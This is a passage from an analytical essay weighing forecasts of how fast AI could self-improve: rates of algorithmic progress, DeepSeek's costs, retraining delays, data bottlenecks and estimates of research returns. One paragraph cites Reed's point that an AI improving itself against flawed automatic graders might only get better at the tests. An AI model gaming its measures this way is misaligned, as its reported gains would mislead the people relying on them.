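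Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made a more detailed objection in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that before anyone has an efficient version of a brain-like algorithm, someone will have an inefficient one, perhaps combined with a language model. An inefficient version works best with a lot of hardware, so he expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also thinks a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress, because modern language models took many years to develop even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

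Byrnes had partly anticipated this in 2023. He argues that because researchers run many more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, a university group or a startup might find the algorithm and improve it with the hardware it has. He also can't think of anything that would let the method do impressive work yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

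Greenblatt replies that an early version might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, and that closing that gap would take time. He also estimates from AlphaZero's record that going from a skilled human to strongly superhuman takes 30 to 300 times the computation. At the upper figure, a group with ten chips would need more than eleven years to do the equivalent of 300 of Byrnes's two-week training runs. A developer with 10,000 such chips could do it in about four days, if the method could use them all efficiently. The extra training would therefore slow the transition only if the discoverer had no access to a large cluster. The main disagreement is over the thousandfold inefficiency, because removing it requires new ideas.

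### How quickly does training get cheaper?

Past algorithmic progress gives some idea of how long such inefficiencies last, but estimates of its speed range from less than 2× to 60× a year. Anson Ho and colleagues produced the best-known figure in 2024 from hundreds of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance fell by almost 3× a year, or about 22,000× over the period.

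A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure capability more broadly. They combined results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into a single score for each model, and assumed that the score depends on training compute in this way:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same methods. They then calculated how fast *b* was rising among leading models. With *k* at 0.168 and *b* rising by 0.297 a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of:

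e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The 6× figure depends heavily on *k*, which they could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives 4×, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Their range across all three is 1× to 50×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author found the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far, and fitted a line to estimate how fast that minimum was falling. Between 2023 and 2025, the median fall was 16× a year, and a weighted average was almost 60×. In one comparison, the Chinese company Alibaba needed about a tenth of the computation to beat its own model from seven and a half months earlier, equivalent to about 40× a year.

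These numbers vary even more than those of Ho and colleagues. The minimum training compute fell by 2× a year at one score and by 30,000× at another, partly because Grok 3 was the first model to reach the second score and a model from Anthropic that took much less compute followed about a week later. The short gap between the two releases exaggerates the rate, since training methods didn't become ten times as efficient in a week. The author's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×. In a discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the method unreliable but agreed that 3× was too low for catching up.

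The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Ho's 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while the later ones include improvements such as reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. MIRI's estimate also includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model looks very efficient because its training total leaves out the computation used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models as far as they could identify them. Some recent models also use much more computation when answering a question, which makes their training look more efficient than it would if they had to answer at once.

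Developers' figures can also mislead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving by about 4× a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and communication problems cut their utilisation from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5× improvement in its methods. But an estimate of the company's growth in computing power that assumes a constant 60% utilisation already includes that gain.

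### Improvements that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000× gain. They trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each change saved. Together, the changes they tested made a small transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that many language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after including estimates from other research for changes they hadn't tested, such as better data, they could explain a gain of only about 76×.

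Scale accounts for much of the rest. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the researchers used more computation, from about 8× at a low level of performance to 29× at a higher one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives 352×. A better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more data contributes a further 3.7×, and changes that help equally at every scale contribute 2.6×. Together, these multiply to roughly 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of this progress, measured in logarithms, to the two changes that depend on scale, the transformer and the better rule for dividing computation.

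Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. An earlier version of their paper gave a total of 6,930×, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses. But the general pattern is plausible, and it changes what "3× a year" means. If a developer adopts the transformer once and then only buys more chips, its advantage over the LSTM keeps growing, even though it makes no algorithmic progress relative to the previous year's transformer.

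Small groups benefit less from methods like these, and they may not recognise a good one, because an algorithm that wins at large scale could look ordinary or even worse in a small experiment. The transformer didn't have that problem, since an eightfold advantage is easy to notice. Gundlach and colleagues also found that progress was concentrated in a few large steps, which fits Byrnes's belief that a single new idea could change a great deal. But those steps helped people with large computers most, and Byrnes needs one that helps on a single graphics card.

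*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separated the effects of model design and data by combining openly published training methods from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. In runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year. Patel and Han warn that small models benefit unusually from carefully chosen text, and that many design changes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because so much of that progress may come from better data.

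The table shows how much it would cost, at each rate, to match a $100 million training run two years later if chip prices did not change.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Open methods and text, small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | $41 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, at the scale of leading models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | $23 million |
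| Ho's 2024 estimate | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | $11 million |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6× | $2.8 million |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | $390,000 to $28,000 |

### Does this history support a sudden breakthrough?

Byrnes draws encouragement for his own forecast from the low estimates. He thinks that improvements to the learning algorithm itself, after the transformer and the better rule for using data, have added less than 10× since 2018. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests this breakdown:

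6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

The factors are guesses that Byrnes chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He infers from this account that researchers get close to the best they can do with a new method fairly quickly, without spending thousands of person-years on successive improvements. If the same is true of a brain-like algorithm, its first working version will already be nearly as efficient as later ones. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected, apparently correctly, that Byrnes had left out reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which let a smaller model match a larger one and so count as gains in efficiency.

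A bigger problem with the comparison is that nobody has turned a crude brain-like learner into one as efficient as the brain, and the history of language models can't show how long that would take. Language models may be close to the best that transformers can do, but they still need thousands of times as much text as a person. Byrnes himself doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence. He adds that his expected method would make experiments cheap and wouldn't depend on special training data, so researchers could improve it much faster than they improved language models. That follows if the method needs as little computation as he thinks, but it isn't evidence that the method does.

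### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In January 2025, many people took the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that advanced AI had become cheap, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published the month before, gives 2.788 million chip-hours for training, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. According to the report, that sum excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments.

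It also leaves out the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about two months, and they would cost $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that the company's servers had cost well over $1 billion in total. If the final run made up the same share of V3's research and training computing as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (9.6% to 22.6%), that computing cost about $25–58 million in all, not counting salaries.

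V3's training compute was also not unusually low for its date. The usual rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. Compute therefore fell by a factor of about 2.9 a year, very close to Ho's 2024 estimate. V3 was better than the original GPT-4 on most tests, so the real gain was larger, but the comparison is hardly evidence of a break from the earlier trend.

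DeepSeek also knew that models this good were possible and roughly how others had built them. OpenAI said at the time that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have saved more work. Whether or not that is true, a company that follows avoids most of the failed experiments that the leader paid for, so its costs are a poor guide to what the leader spent on the original discovery.

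Efficiency also improves at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, though its training run was probably smaller. But OpenAI, one of the biggest spenders in the industry, had already paid for GPT-4.5 and a great deal of other research, so the cost of the final run leaves out much of what the company spent to reach GPT-5.

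Imitation that needs less computation would still affect who has AGI, and how soon. Suppose one developer reaches it, and another has a hundredth of its computing power. If the computation required falls by 3× a year, the smaller developer can match the first system after about four years. At 16× a year it needs 20 months, and at 60× a little over 13 months. A transition of a few months would be over before the smaller developer caught up at any of these rates, unless AI itself sped up the imitation. If the transition took two years, the most that Byrnes allows, the smaller developer could catch up in time at 16× or 60× a year.

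## Would retraining each new generation slow a runaway improvement?

An AI that finds a better way to build its successor still has to train the successor. The largest training runs have taken about three months each since 2023. If every improvement has to wait for a new run, no machine can go from human level to superintelligence in the hours or days that Bostrom and Vinge described.

A transition within months is still possible, because the length of a training run limits how often AI can improve, not how much better each generation can be than the last. In one of Ord's equations, every generation adds the square of its own capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. If every generation took three months, this would take a year. Ord chose the equation to make a mathematical point, and nobody has evidence that AI research yields such steep gains.

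Tom Davidson, who built the later version of Cotra's model, estimated the delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper as a rough research note. Davidson used two methods and got quite different answers.

### Six doublings instead of five

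The theoretical version uses a standard model from economics, in which good ideas get harder to find but better AI also means more and better researchers. If the second effect is stronger, progress accelerates. Davidson measures the acceleration by *N*, the number of times software efficiency must double before software progress goes twice as fast. His median estimate is about five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

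He then adds retraining as a second step that follows each round of software improvement. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, both steps have to take half as long. Five doublings of efficiency halve the research time. A sixth can halve the training time. Developers would normally use that doubling to train a better model with the same compute, but they could instead train an equally good model with half the compute, in half the time. So the pace of progress doubles after six doublings of efficiency rather than five.

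If software efficiency takes *D* months to double at first, each later doubling is a little quicker, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

time to infinity = *D* × *N* ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × *D* × *N*

Raising *N* from five to six makes the explosion take 20% longer, whatever *D* is. If *N* were one, retraining would raise it to two and the explosion would take twice as long. Retraining therefore lengthens the most extreme scenarios by the largest proportion. The delay might be smaller than this, because developers keep improving their software while the next model trains.

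"Infinity" is the date at which the curve in the equations becomes vertical. Davidson uses it to mark the end of the explosion and expects AI to reach some other limit first. Ord expects training time to stop shrinking at some finite length, which would end this kind of growth before the curve became vertical. A machine would become superintelligent before the date of infinity, but the model can't show how long before, since nobody knows how much software efficiency superintelligence requires.

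### A simulation that starts with a 100-day run

In Davidson's second version, a spreadsheet, a developer has just trained an AGI with 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days and now uses the same computing power to improve it. Software efficiency doubles about once a month at first, roughly ten times as fast as it was doubling when he wrote. Without retraining, all the computing power goes to research and every discovery takes effect at once. With retraining, half goes to research and half to training the AI further, and the AI's productivity grows in proportion to its total effective training compute.

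| Doublings of efficiency before progress goes twice as fast | Months to infinity without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The last row also assumes that software initially improves at least twice as fast as in the other rows. From these results, Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take 100 days when AI research becomes fully automated. He considers an explosion that fast much more plausible if runs have already shrunk to a month or less.

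The simulated explosion starts slowly because new training at first adds little to the 100 days of training the AI has already had. Total effective compute is 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. (The note's text gives 100 times for day 200, which contradicts its table.) At the 10.7-fold annual growth that Crox reported for recent years, a 13-fold increase would take about 13 months. Growth over the first 200 days is therefore only about twice as fast as in recent years, and most of the growth comes later.

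The simulation assumes that the AI keeps everything it has learned, but a new design might have to start again from nothing, as Cegłowski argued in the original objection. However, training methods in the simulation are four times as efficient after 60 days, so half the cluster could then repeat the original 100-day run in 50 days, and each later restart would be quicker.

### Why the two answers differ

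Retraining makes the explosion 20% longer in the theory, but about three times as long in the simulation. Davidson explains that the theory assumes developers gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so training is already short by the time software is improving ten times as fast as before. In the simulation, automation arrives suddenly, when a training run still takes 100 days.

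His explanation leaves out a simpler cause of part of the difference. The version with retraining gives research only half the computing power, which by his figures increases the time a doubling of research takes from 30 days to 60. That alone would turn 5 months into 10, which is exactly the result for a 30-day first run, so almost all of the delay in that case comes from sharing the chips rather than waiting for training. With a 100-day first run, waiting turns the 10 months into 16. Real developers already divide their chips between research and training, so a comparison with the version without retraining overstates the delay they would see in practice.

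Whether training runs will have shortened in time depends partly on how gradually automation arrives. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR's assessment of Anthropic, done at the company's request. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. If the estimate is right, the acceleration has begun well before full automation, as the theory assumes.

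However, a doubling gives developers no reason to shorten their runs yet. With Epoch AI's growth rates, the formula of Sevilla and colleagues gives a best run length of 4.8 months when algorithms improve twice as fast, and runs usually last three months. Algorithms would have to improve more than three times as fast before a three-month run became too long. If software efficiency doubled every month, as in Davidson's simulation, the best length would be about six weeks. Automation could also advance faster than developers shorten their runs. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, a period with room for only two three-month runs. The simulation with a 30-day first run therefore seems more realistic than either the theory or the 100-day version.

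### Can a run shrink that much?

Halving the compute for a training run halves its length only if the chips can process the smaller job just as efficiently. Davidson warns that if they can't, retraining could slow the explosion much more.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time allowed. A run at that limit must use a quarter of the compute to finish in half the time. Halving the training time therefore takes two doublings of efficiency instead of one, which raises *N* from five to seven and makes the explosion 40% longer than it would be without retraining. The delay is bigger, but progress still accelerates.

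Davidson's hypothetical AGI may already be too large to train in 100 days. On 2024 hardware, the estimated limit for a run of that length was about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of what he assumes. That estimate is very rough, though, so a run of the size he assumes may well be feasible. Slow feedback sets a firmer minimum on training time, since a run that includes two-week research projects must take at least two weeks.

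### Improvements that need no new training run

AI can also improve between training runs. Davidson's examples include better instructions, better use of tools, and quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits so that the same chips can run more copies. Ord adds changes to a model's harness (the software that gives it tools and manages its work) and fine-tuning (a comparatively short round of further training on a finished model). These changes can take effect within hours or days. Davidson left them out of the version with retraining. He says they could allow a very fast takeoff without training from scratch if they are large enough.

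Some of them have obvious limits. Cutting each parameter from 16 bits to 4 makes a model four times smaller, but nobody can repeat that step indefinitely, because each parameter must hold some information. Better instructions can only bring out abilities the model already has. Fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning could improve a model further, since they change its parameters and can teach it new skills. Anthropic may already have built several of its 2026 models this way from a single pretraining run. Chan and colleagues list repeatedly improving one model as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

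### What would the next generation learn from?

A new training run needs data as well as chips. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data among the inputs that could hold back the feedback loop. But it also cites an argument that most algorithmic progress reduces the amount of data needed, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

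Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers three kinds of shortage: too little data, low-quality data, and data that leaves out necessary skills. It treats quantity as the least worrying. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate gains in efficiency, and a more efficient method gets the same capability from less data as well as less compute. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments.

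This reply is weaker than it looks, because most estimates of efficiency measure savings in compute, and a method can save a lot of compute without needing fewer examples. The author concedes elsewhere in the paper that it is unclear how much more efficiently language models now learn from data.

Data quality is a more serious problem. Developers have been improving their training data by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate good work. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI is better than the bankers, their demonstrations no longer help. Forethought calls this level the "human-quality ceiling". Above it, AI has to produce better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or practising on problems whose answers it can check. It can do this because checking an answer is often easier than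 finding it, but the process takes more time and compute than copying an expert.

The author expects the lack of human examples to slow progress without preventing acceleration. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second about six weeks. The second step is still four times as fast as the first.

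The conclusion depends on the handicap being about equal at each step. If the first step took 50% longer but the second took six times as long, both would last six months and progress would not accelerate. That could happen if people and AI systems found each new level of work much harder to check than the last. The author gives no evidence on this, but it would take a large increase in the handicap, fourfold between the two steps, to cancel the acceleration.

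The size of the delay is also uncertain. In Patel and Han's experiments, about two-thirds of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from better data rather than better model designs. If data stopped improving at human level and designs kept improving at the same pace, each step would take about three times as long. Forethought's author expects a shorter delay, assuming that data will keep improving above human level but with more effort, and would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long. Data for some subjects is already close to human level, and the author argues that if progress in those subjects hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

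### The paradigm tax

The third shortage would come from AI's own discoveries. Language models are good at working with the transformer because their training data includes millions of articles, questions and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax".

The author says the explosion would start when a company's AI systems, working alone, could make as much research progress as its human researchers working alone. The AI systems would probably get there through speed, numbers and knowledge, while still needing far more examples than people do to learn something. So early in the explosion, an AI that matched human researchers on familiar methods could fall behind them again on the methods it had just invented.

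Adding the AI's own papers to the next model's training data would help only a little, because a model that needs millions of examples can't learn much from a handful. The AI could write many tutorials, exercises and programs for each new technique. That would take compute, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. A company could avoid this by staying with familiar techniques, but it would give up promising ideas.

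People also start with little experience of a new technique, but thousands of copies of an AI could practise it at once and pool what they learned. Forethought expects AI to learn new methods from less material as its learning algorithms improve, so it expects inexperience to slow mostly the early part of the intelligence explosion.

A reader of the paper suggested that the explosion might not be able to begin until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because researchers need good judgement about which ideas to pursue. As the field advances, they have to keep updating that judgement from a few recent results. If this is right, the paradigm tax delays the start of the explosion rather than slowing its first months. The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems predicted better than experts, in some situations, which research ideas would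 work. They also report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Neither finding involves methods missing from the training data, which is the case that matters here.

### Learning the rest of the world's work

To be superintelligent, an AI must be far better than people at medicine, law, management and nearly everything else, not just AI research. With present methods, AI might need millions of recorded examples of each job, which could take decades to collect.

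Forethought answers that the AI researchers would first invent an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, though a program that has learned only chess can't play Go. The transformer began as a way to process language and now works on images and sound. The new algorithm would need only as much experience as a human worker, and a thousand people in each occupation could supply about 300 years of it by recording their work for four months. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

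Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disputes this in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that the necessary data doesn't exist for most jobs, so learning from data more efficiently wouldn't help. A model can learn programming from millions of programs because programs are themselves text. For most other work, people have written descriptions and advice but left no record of the steps. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

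Reed also doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because an AI can't tell whether it is getting better at a job without seeing real results. On SWE-bench, a standard test of programming, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI that improved itself against such tests might only get better at the tests. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a new product. Reed argues that even a very intelligent simulator couldn't work out that response, because it wouldn't know what millions of people want.

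*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a theoretical result by Zenil that seems to support Reed. According to that result, a language model training on its own output can't improve without limit unless it also builds symbolic models or keeps receiving information from outside. But the result rules out only unlimited improvement, which superintelligence doesn't require. AI research also provides outside information, since every experiment gives a result the AI didn't choose.

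Forethought points out that evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people then used it for string theory. Reed answers that evolution tested learners on a varied set of real problems, which a sealed data centre lacks. Human history therefore shows that a learning algorithm from the physical world can transfer to abstract work, but the AI's algorithm would have to transfer in the opposite direction. Forethought proposes to test for this during development by trying algorithms on digital tasks very different from those they were developed on, and on a few real jobs. That would probably expose an algorithm that had only learned to do well on tests, but it would be less useful for jobs in which success takes years to judge.

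Others who work on training data expect slow progress. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers. He says the shortage of top specialists to hire in each field limits how fast his company can work. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he would expect to need months of recordings to begin with, and the first attempt to learn from them to fail. He thinks such obstacles could lengthen the transition by several years.

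Work in the physical world adds delays that better recordings can't remove. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that learn from their own experience, lists resets, safety, cost and hardware changes among the constraints. For example, after a robot fails to stack boxes, a person or machine has to put them back before it can try again. Self-driving cars took decades to develop because nobody could let them learn by crashing. A teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, which supports Forethought's belief that a much better learner is possible, although the teenager has already spent sixteen years moving around in the same world.

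Reed's objection is strongest for work like running a company, where results depend on how other people react and take years to appear. It is weaker for AI research, because the developer has the experts, the experiments and the results in-house. Reed also treats coding as an exception. If both sides are partly right, AI could become superhuman at AI research within months, then take another year or several years to outdo people at most other work. An AI that was superhuman only at AI research would not be superintelligent as defined here, but it could already be extremely powerful.

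Forethought's supporters and critics mostly agree about physical experiments. Transformer reports that even Amodei, who expects very fast progress, accepts that some experiments must run one after another, and gives the example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Human scientists would have to wait just as long, so the delay would limit what a superintelligence could discover, but it could still be far better than people at research.

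## Can AI improve itself quickly without ever more chips and money?

Retraining and data shortages would lengthen a software intelligence explosion, but the explosion has to start first. It starts only if AI systems, working on chips their developer already owns, find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. Economists sum up this contest in one number, *r*:

*r* = how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles

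Cumulative research effort is all the work researchers have done on the problem so far. Suppose they have put in 10,000 person-years. If another 10,000 would double efficiency once, *r* is 1. If they would double it twice, quadrupling it, *r* is 2.

### Why 1 is the threshold

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the threshold with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four systems need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the number of papers needed triples while the number of systems only doubles.

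If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many fit into eight months. In the long run, *r* is about 0.6 in the fading series and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

If AI does all the research and twice as many AI researchers do twice as much of it, the general rule is:

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

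The table applies this rule to an explosion in which the first doubling takes a month. Eth and Davidson think a doubling time of one or two months is plausible once AI has taken over the research, down from about six months when they wrote.

| *r* | First five doublings, in days | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
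| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

An *r* below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a burst of progress. Even at 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to the yearly gains of leading systems from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The burst would also come when AI was already as good at research as the people it replaced. The difference between 0.7 and 1.2 becomes large only later, when a further gain takes years at 0.7 but weeks at 1.2.

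In his work on retraining, Davidson's median estimate is that progress goes twice as fast after five doublings of efficiency. By the same rule, this corresponds to an *r* of 1.25, which is not far above the threshold.

### Estimating *r* from the past

Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation, because human research shows how quickly improvements get harder to find. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson use a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year and growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. That gives an *r* of 4, which they advise readers to treat with great caution.

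| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed to learn video games and similar tasks | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Except for the last row, these estimates come from Epoch AI. Eth and Davidson rely most on the one for image recognition, where the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. They then adjust *r* upwards for two reasons. Better prompting, tools and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might double *r*, and new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure might double it again. Their best guess is 1 to 4, before they allow for a fixed stock of chips.

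An *r* well above 1 would not be unusual for a technology. Davidson earlier estimated it at about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though he and Eth say these figures may be too high. But the upward adjustments for AI software are judgements, and either one is large enough to move *r* from below 1, where progress fades, to above 1, where it accelerates. *r* also has to fall eventually, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much, and at that limit further research would achieve nothing.

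### How much progress, and how fast?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this reasoning into a forecast. Their starting point is AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the company gets no more chips. They chose ranges for three uncertain quantities and ran the model many times with values drawn at random:

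| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| *r* when the explosion starts | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible efficiency gain before software reaches its limits | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times | not given |

They measured the results in years of progress at the recent overall pace. They credit software with half of that pace, so software alone would need to make six years' worth of its own progress to produce three years of overall progress. Their examples of three years' overall progress are the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 and from GPT-3.5 to o3.

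| Total progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Whether this would be sudden depends on how far superintelligence is from the starting point. Davidson and Houlden very roughly estimate that a superintelligent AI researcher, as *AI 2027* defines it, is six years of progress beyond their starting point. Their table implies a chance of between 20% and 60% of reaching that level within a year, and between 10% and 40% within four months. Reaching superintelligence in everything else would take longer.

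These percentages are only as reliable as the ranges behind them. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up follows directly from the range they chose for *r*. If *r* is equally likely to fall within any doubling between 0.4 and 3.6, it has a 58% chance of being above 1. Their estimate of the distance to the limits of software is even less certain. They assume a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP and estimate that it could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, which would reduce it to 10²⁴ FLOP, the plain lifetime anchor. Their estimate of further efficiency gains rests on a list of possible improvements and, as they admit, a fair amount of guesswork.

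Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and others expect a smaller or a faster explosion than it predicts. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Mechanize doubt that an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The median forecast in *AI 2027* is so fast that Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20% chance of anything faster.

### Experiments need chips

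Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for computing power one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests in AI use a lot of computation. If a company replaces a thousand people with a million AI researchers and buys no chips, each AI gets a thousandth of the computing time each person had, and most of the new ideas would have to wait to be tested.

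The objection also casts doubt on the historical estimates of *r*. Those estimates compare software progress with the number of researchers, but the researchers were also getting more chips every year. If growing computing power caused half of the progress, *r* for a fixed stock of chips is half as large. For image recognition, it would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Eth and Davidson themselves halve their range for *r*, from 1–4 to about 0.5–2.

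AIs that do research might get more out of each chip. If an algorithm makes it possible to train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can run experiments of that kind. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. With plenty of AI labour, a company could check every experiment for bugs before running it, watch it constantly, and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. It could also concentrate on prompts and tools, which take little computation to test.

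These replies work best for improvements that show up in small models. Cheaper training doesn't give a company more experiments at full scale, because a full-scale experiment is by definition one that uses as much computation as the company's largest run. And some improvements, such as the transformer's growing advantage over older networks, depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the extreme case with this formula:

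capability = the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. Real progress is unlikely to depend on compute this strictly, but even a weaker dependence lowers *r* when the chips stay the same.

### Can more thinking replace more chips?

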